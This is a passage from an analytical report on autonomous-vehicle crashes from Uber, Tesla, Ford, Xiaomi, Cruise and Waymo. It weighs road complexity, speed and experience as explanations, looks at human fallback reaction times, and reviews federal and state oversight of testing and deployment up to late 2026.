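| Ford, San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Freeways | 2 | Inside | Detection in Philadelphia, unknown in San Antonio | Driver | NHTSA and the NTSB |
| Xiaomi, Tongling, 2025 | Freeway with roadworks | 2 | Inside, as far as is known | Not established; the warning came late | Driver | China's industry ministry |
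| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | City street | 4 | Inside | Planning, then the response after impact | Nobody | California's DMV, then Cruise |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | City streets | 4 | Inside | Prediction and planning | Remote assistant, if asked | Waymo and NHTSA |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Street near a school | 4 | Inside | Possibly planning (speed) | Nobody | NHTSA and the NTSB |
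| Waymo and flooding, 2026 | 40 mph road | 4 | Inside | Planning | Remote assistant, if asked | Waymo |
| Waymo and closed lanes, 2026 | Freeways | 4 | Freeway inside, closed lanes outside | Classification or planning | Remote assistant, if asked | Waymo, then California's DMV |

These cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Only the Autopilot drivers in Florida were clearly on roads where the system wasn't meant to be used, and locking Autopilot out of such roads might have prevented those crashes. Uber, Ford and Cruise had chosen or approved the roads where their cars crashed, which weakens the idea that the cars mostly fail where their makers never meant them to drive.

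### Rules that suited ordinary traffic

Several failures involved a rule that usually worked well. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's software paused before emergency braking, Tesla's needed the camera and radar to agree about some obstacles, and Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph. Cruise's car pulled over to get out of the traffic lane, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses because the software calculated that they were in the way.

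Each rule reduced a common nuisance and made a rare danger worse. Road testing makes such a rule look better than it is, because engineers collect plenty of evidence for it and almost none against it. A fleet that brakes for shadows does so every day, but it may drive for years before one of its cars has a person underneath it.

These rules failed on city streets, highways with crossings and freeways, so they don't explain a difference in performance between types of road. Their failures do suggest that, before a crash happens, a reviewer should check any rule that holds back the brakes or moves a stopped car. Not every case fits this pattern. It isn't clear from Xiaomi's log why its car reacted so late, and there is no sign that such a rule played a part in Santa Monica.

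### Complexity

City streets have more kinds of road users, doing more kinds of things, and some of the failures depended on that variety. Uber's software had to predict the path of a woman pushing a bicycle across a fast street. Cruise's had to predict that a collision in the next lane might throw someone into the Cruise car's lane. Waymo's had to determine why a school bus had stopped, and Tesla's had to read traffic lights, which freeways don't have.

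Waymo's crash rates are evidence against complexity as the main explanation, since some of its cars' largest advantages over human drivers are at junctions and around pedestrians. Junctions may still be hard for the software, because the comparison is with people, who find them hard too.

The San Antonio crash is also hard to explain this way. A stopped car on a straight, lit freeway is a simple scene, and another driver avoided the car with a quick lane change.

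Roadworks and police traffic breaks make freeways complex too, though less often than city streets. An explanation based on complexity therefore doesn't predict that systems should cope with freeways and fail in cities.

### Speed

Speed explains the Ford and Xiaomi crashes much better. All three cars were travelling at more than 70 mph, and none braked early enough to stop.

The weakness seems to be widespread. In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, automatic emergency braking performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for meeting its braking standard from 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Land Line that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".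 Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

All three Ford and Xiaomi crashes happened at night, so darkness may explain some of the apparent effect of speed.

Speed does little to explain the errors that the cars made when they had enough time to avoid them. Cruise's car dragged the woman at less than 8 mph. Waymo's cars stopped for some school buses and then passed them. On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to drive around patrol cars that had slowed the rest of the traffic. Human drivers also have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so higher speed alone doesn't make a road more dangerous.

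But speed does make an error more harmful and harder to correct, which is the main justification for California's freeway-only order.

### Experience

Waymo's cars and Tesla's Autopilot each did worse on the roads for which their makers had prepared them less. Waymo had carried passengers on surface streets for years before it opened its freeway service, and within five months of the launch its cars were driving into closed lanes. Tesla designed Autopilot for roads without cross traffic, and two drivers using it died under crossing trucks. Road complexity or speed alone can't explain why Waymo's weak point was freeways while Autopilot's was roads with junctions, because both systems would then have had the same weak point.

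Experience did not prevent failures caused by the makers' design decisions, though. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, but its software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Ford's cars crashed on freeways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. Waymo introduced its school-bus defect in an August 2025 software release, after its cars had driven more than 100 million miles, mostly on the kinds of street where the defect appeared.

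Past miles are useful only if they include the situation in question and the software hasn't changed much since. Jang's insurance study illustrates how slowly useful experience builds up. Its model bases only 12 to 46 percent of each of the four cities' estimated crash rates on that city's own record and the rest on the wider pool of data. Waymo has far less freeway driving than city driving to learn from.

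It's also hard to separate the effect of inexperience from the difficulty of freeways. Companies start where they expect to do well, so Waymo may have left freeways until late because they were harder for a driverless car. If inexperience was the main problem, its cars should enter a smaller share of the closures they encounter as they drive more freeway miles. Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring of 2026 and 11 in the autumn. That is no clear improvement, but we can't tell whether the share fell without knowing how many closures the cars encountered.

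Of the three explanations, experience best predicts which roads a system will handle badly, and speed best predicts how much harm a crash will cause. Complexity is the weakest explanation, although the common claim about highways and cities is based on it.

### What the human fallbacks had to do

Most of these systems relied on a person to catch the software's errors. The table compares how much time that person had, after subtracting braking time.

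| Person | What prompted them | Time left to react | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator in Tempe | An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve | Steer and brake |
| Ford driver in San Antonio | Two warnings to look at the road | 9.5 seconds from the first clear view | Steer and brake |
| Xiaomi driver in Tongling | An obstacle warning | None to 1.5 seconds from the warning | Steer and brake |
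| Tesla driver whose car fails to slow for a red light at 45 mph | Nothing | 1.9 seconds | Steer and brake |
| Waymo's remote assistant in Austin | A question from the software | No fixed limit while the car stood still | Answer the question |

Drivers in Horrey and Wickens' simulator took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, so the Xiaomi and Tesla drivers had little or no time to spare. In Tempe and San Antonio, a person who was watching had enough time to respond, but had to stay attentive to a vehicle that rarely needed attention.

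NHTSA has treated staying attentive mainly as the driver's job. When it was asked to set performance standards for driver monitoring and then require such monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that drivers using these systems are expected to stay "fully and continuously engaged", and added that distraction was already a known safety issue. Drivers were distracted before automation, and telling them to pay attention has never stopped it, which is a reason to design these systems with distraction in mind.

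A company can train and supervise a paid operator, which should make test cars safer than private cars with similar software. Uber trained its operators but rarely checked the camera footage. In a private car, only the car's own system monitors the driver, and Ford's system counted a glance of 0.2 seconds as attention.

Remote assistants face a different problem, because the number of questions they answer can matter more than their reaction time. The one in Austin had a clear question about a stationary car and still gave the wrong answer. If a fleet sends 5,000 questions a day and assistants get one in 1,000 wrong (both numbers are invented), five cars a day will act on a wrong answer.

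Remote help is also less useful on a freeway because a car travelling at 65 mph covers 290 metres if it waits ten seconds for an answer. A company that relies on remote staff in the city can't assume they will protect its cars as well on freeways.

Police officers and firefighters now have to step in when self-driving cars fail, though they never agreed to do so. On Interstate 280, highway patrol officers had to block a Waymo car with their cruisers. Four months earlier, Morrison had objected to such interference. Crews who reach an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", he said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

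### Who could have stopped the driving

Oversight is easiest to compare by asking who could have stopped the driving before it did harm, and on what evidence.

Uber's managers could have stopped the tests in Tempe, and they knew that some operators used their phones. Arizona's governor could also have suspended the tests, but the state had never asked Uber for a safety plan, which might have given him a reason to do so.

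Before the Delray Beach crash, both Tesla and NHTSA knew that Autopilot handled crossing vehicles poorly. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, and NHTSA could have pressed Tesla to do so instead of closing its investigation.

Ford knew the speed above which its cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, but didn't mention it in the owner's manual. A regulator could have learned of this limit only by asking about it or testing a car at 75 mph.

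Cruise's leaders had the evidence within hours and kept the fleet running. California's DMV had the power to stop the cars but did not yet have the full video. In Austin, the school district had evidence that Waymo's cars were passing its buses, but it could only ask the company to stop.

In most of these cases, the people who had the evidence either lacked the power to act on it or had that power and did nothing. California's freeway order is the clearest exception. The DMV had authority over Waymo's permit, knew that cars were still entering closed lanes after a recall, and acted before anyone was injured. Waymo had restricted its own freeway service earlier in the year but resumed it before solving the problem.

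The NTSB often has the best evidence, but the Eno Center for Transportation explains that the Department of Transportation only has to answer its recommendations in writing, not adopt them. Many refusals relate to cost. Federal agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, while the NTSB can make a recommendation without doing so. This is a fair reason for some refusals, but NHTSA is still the body that has to act. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, said that if the agency didn't take charge, "we're only going to see more problems" (Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020)).

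Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, reports that under the federal strategy of September 2026, the Department of Transportation regards a traffic violation by an automated car as possible evidence of a safety defect. This could bring evidence to the agency sooner. In Austin, for example, the public learned of the problem from school-bus citations before any child was hurt.

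### Federal rules in late 2026

No federal agency has to approve a self-driving car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights rather than driving skill. Tesla did this for the Cybercab. NHTSA began examining the certification only after the first cars entered service in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. A company whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask for an exemption. Zoox, which Amazon owns, received one for taxis without a steering wheel or pedals.

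According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, developers don't have to show the federal government a plan for testing safely, and their voluntary self-assessments have "very limited benefit". The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed its Tempe recommendation to Uber in April 2024.

NHTSA now plans the first standards for driving competence, which would define skills that an automated car must have and objective, repeatable tests for each. The Office of Management and Budget lists the rule at the earliest stage, with a request for public comment scheduled for October 2026. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) described NHTSA's recent proposals on tyres and on lamps for automated cars, and a workshop planned for December, but did not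 mention that request.

Morrison wants to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Lockridge (2026) writes in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that they could eventually set minimum requirements a car must meet before deployment, but are far from final.

A finished standard can take years to apply. NHTSA completed its emergency-braking rule in May 2024, and under the proposed extension large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply. On the same schedule, a driving standard completed in January 2029 would apply from 2036. NHTSA could set a much earlier date for taxi fleets, whose owners can update the software remotely.

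Two bills in Congress would change the rules faster. The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal standards for automated cars by September 2027. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Developers could carry paying passengers while testing, within limits the Secretary of Transportation sets, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*.

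The same bill would stop states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of automated driving systems "in whole or in part". It's unclear whether this would prevent an order like California's, because a court might have to decide whether closing one type of road to a company counts as a partial prohibition. If a court decided that it does, states would lose the power California used to issue its order, which is the clearest example of a regulator acting before an injury.

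The bill would weaken the evidence available to regulators by allowing later crash reports, but could improve it by adding mileage, which federal crash data currently lack. Companies would have 30 days to report a crash, or 10 days after learning of it, whereas NHTSA now requires reports of serious crashes within five days. An earlier draft also required quarterly figures for miles driven in paid service, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

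The BUILD America 250 Act would set a stricter test, but only for commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. Manufacturers would have to present a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026.

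### State permits

Until Congress or NHTSA acts, the rules for testing depend mainly on the state. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists 28 states that allowed some form of deployment in July 2026, eight that allowed only testing and 14 with no specific law. The 28 include Louisiana, which allowed only commercial motor vehicles, and Virginia, which allowed only a pilot programme for roadwork trucks.

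Five of the eight testing-only states, including New York and Massachusetts, require a licensed driver in the car. Arkansas requires one for the first six months of a company's operations, and Kansas for the first 12 months. But Kansas exempts vehicles without manual controls, so a Cybercab could skip the year with a licensed driver that a Model Y with the same software would have to complete. The exemption makes sense mechanically, since nobody could take over driving a Cybercab, but it removes a safeguard from cars that already have fewer than any others.

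The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) compared state laws and found that some states approve each testing programme, while others allow full operation if a vehicle meets general criteria. It also found that no state requires more than $10 million in liability cover.

Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run taxis, began enforcing a permit requirement on 28 May 2026. A company applies online and acknowledges a statement that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The permit is free and doesn't expire, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The requirements listed there don't include test results. A car like Uber's in Tempe, with an operator and no paying passengers, wouldn't need a permit.

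Texas can restrict or revoke a permit if the cars have caused serious bodily injury or are likely to, but it must first give the company time to correct the problem. The company can also ask for a review before the decision takes effect. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways five days after the Interstate 280 incident. The Texas procedure protects companies better against a mistaken order, but it may leave dangerous cars on the road for longer.

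### Whether to require proof before testing

In 2019, NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy said NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", and NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said some companies' self-assessments "read like marketing brochures" (The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019)).

Others have since made similar arguments. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, vetoed a bill in 2024 because he wanted a testing period before fully autonomous cars could use the state's roads, but legislators overrode him (Route Fifty, *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready*, 2024). In March 2026, a trade association for small-business truckers opposed the SELF DRIVE Act because it would allow driverless trucks without independent safety checks (FreightWaves, *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road*). The association's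 members also stand to lose work to those trucks, but their objection could still be valid.

The argument against such requirements is that delay also leads to deaths. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the guidance that Homendy criticised, attributed nine out of ten serious crashes to human behaviour, said automation could "save thousands of lives" and warned against "unnecessary or unintended barriers to innovation". In 2025 the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said its changes would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to Future Transport News' *Trump administration introduces new US automated vehicle framework*. Tesla said the SELF DRIVE Act "will save American lives". Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blamed the delay on "the industry that profits when people get injured or killed in car accidents".

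The nine-in-ten figure covers crashes in which people made mistakes, and a self-driving car would not necessarily have avoided all of them, so the figure is weaker support than it seems. Self-driving cars also make their own mistakes, such as continuing to drive with a person under the car.

Waymo's record is better evidence of the harm caused by delay. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace. By Waymo's figures, they have 0.20 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers. Replacing those cars with average drivers for a year would lead to about 40 more such crashes.

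A regulator considering a new company doesn't yet know whether its cars will be that good. Suppose there is a probability *q* that they are unsafe. If *r* stands for the rate of serious crashes per million miles, waiting prevents more harm than it causes when

$$q\,(r_{\text{unsafe}} - r_{\text{human}}) > (1-q)\,(r_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{safe}})$$

Waymo's figures give rates of 0.21 for human drivers and 0.01 for a safe system. If an unsafe system has twice the human rate, waiting is better only when *q*, the probability that the system is unsafe, is above about 49 percent. If it has ten times the human rate, the threshold falls to about 10 percent. The calculation assumes that an unsafe fleet would drive as many miles as a safe one. In practice, somebody would probably stop an unsafe fleet before it drove that far. This strengthens the case against waiting, but only if regulators learn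 about the crashes quickly and have the power to act.

Delaying a test does less harm than delaying a service that already works. Uber's car was driving round a loop with no passengers, so it replaced no human driving. Holding it back could have led to deaths only by postponing a later taxi service, and Uber sold its self-driving unit before launching one. Even a few months' delay would matter more for a developer as successful as Waymo.

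Crash statistics can't prove that a car is safe before it has driven, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended a much less demanding requirement, that experts review a plan for managing a test's risks, which they can do without predicting a crash rate.
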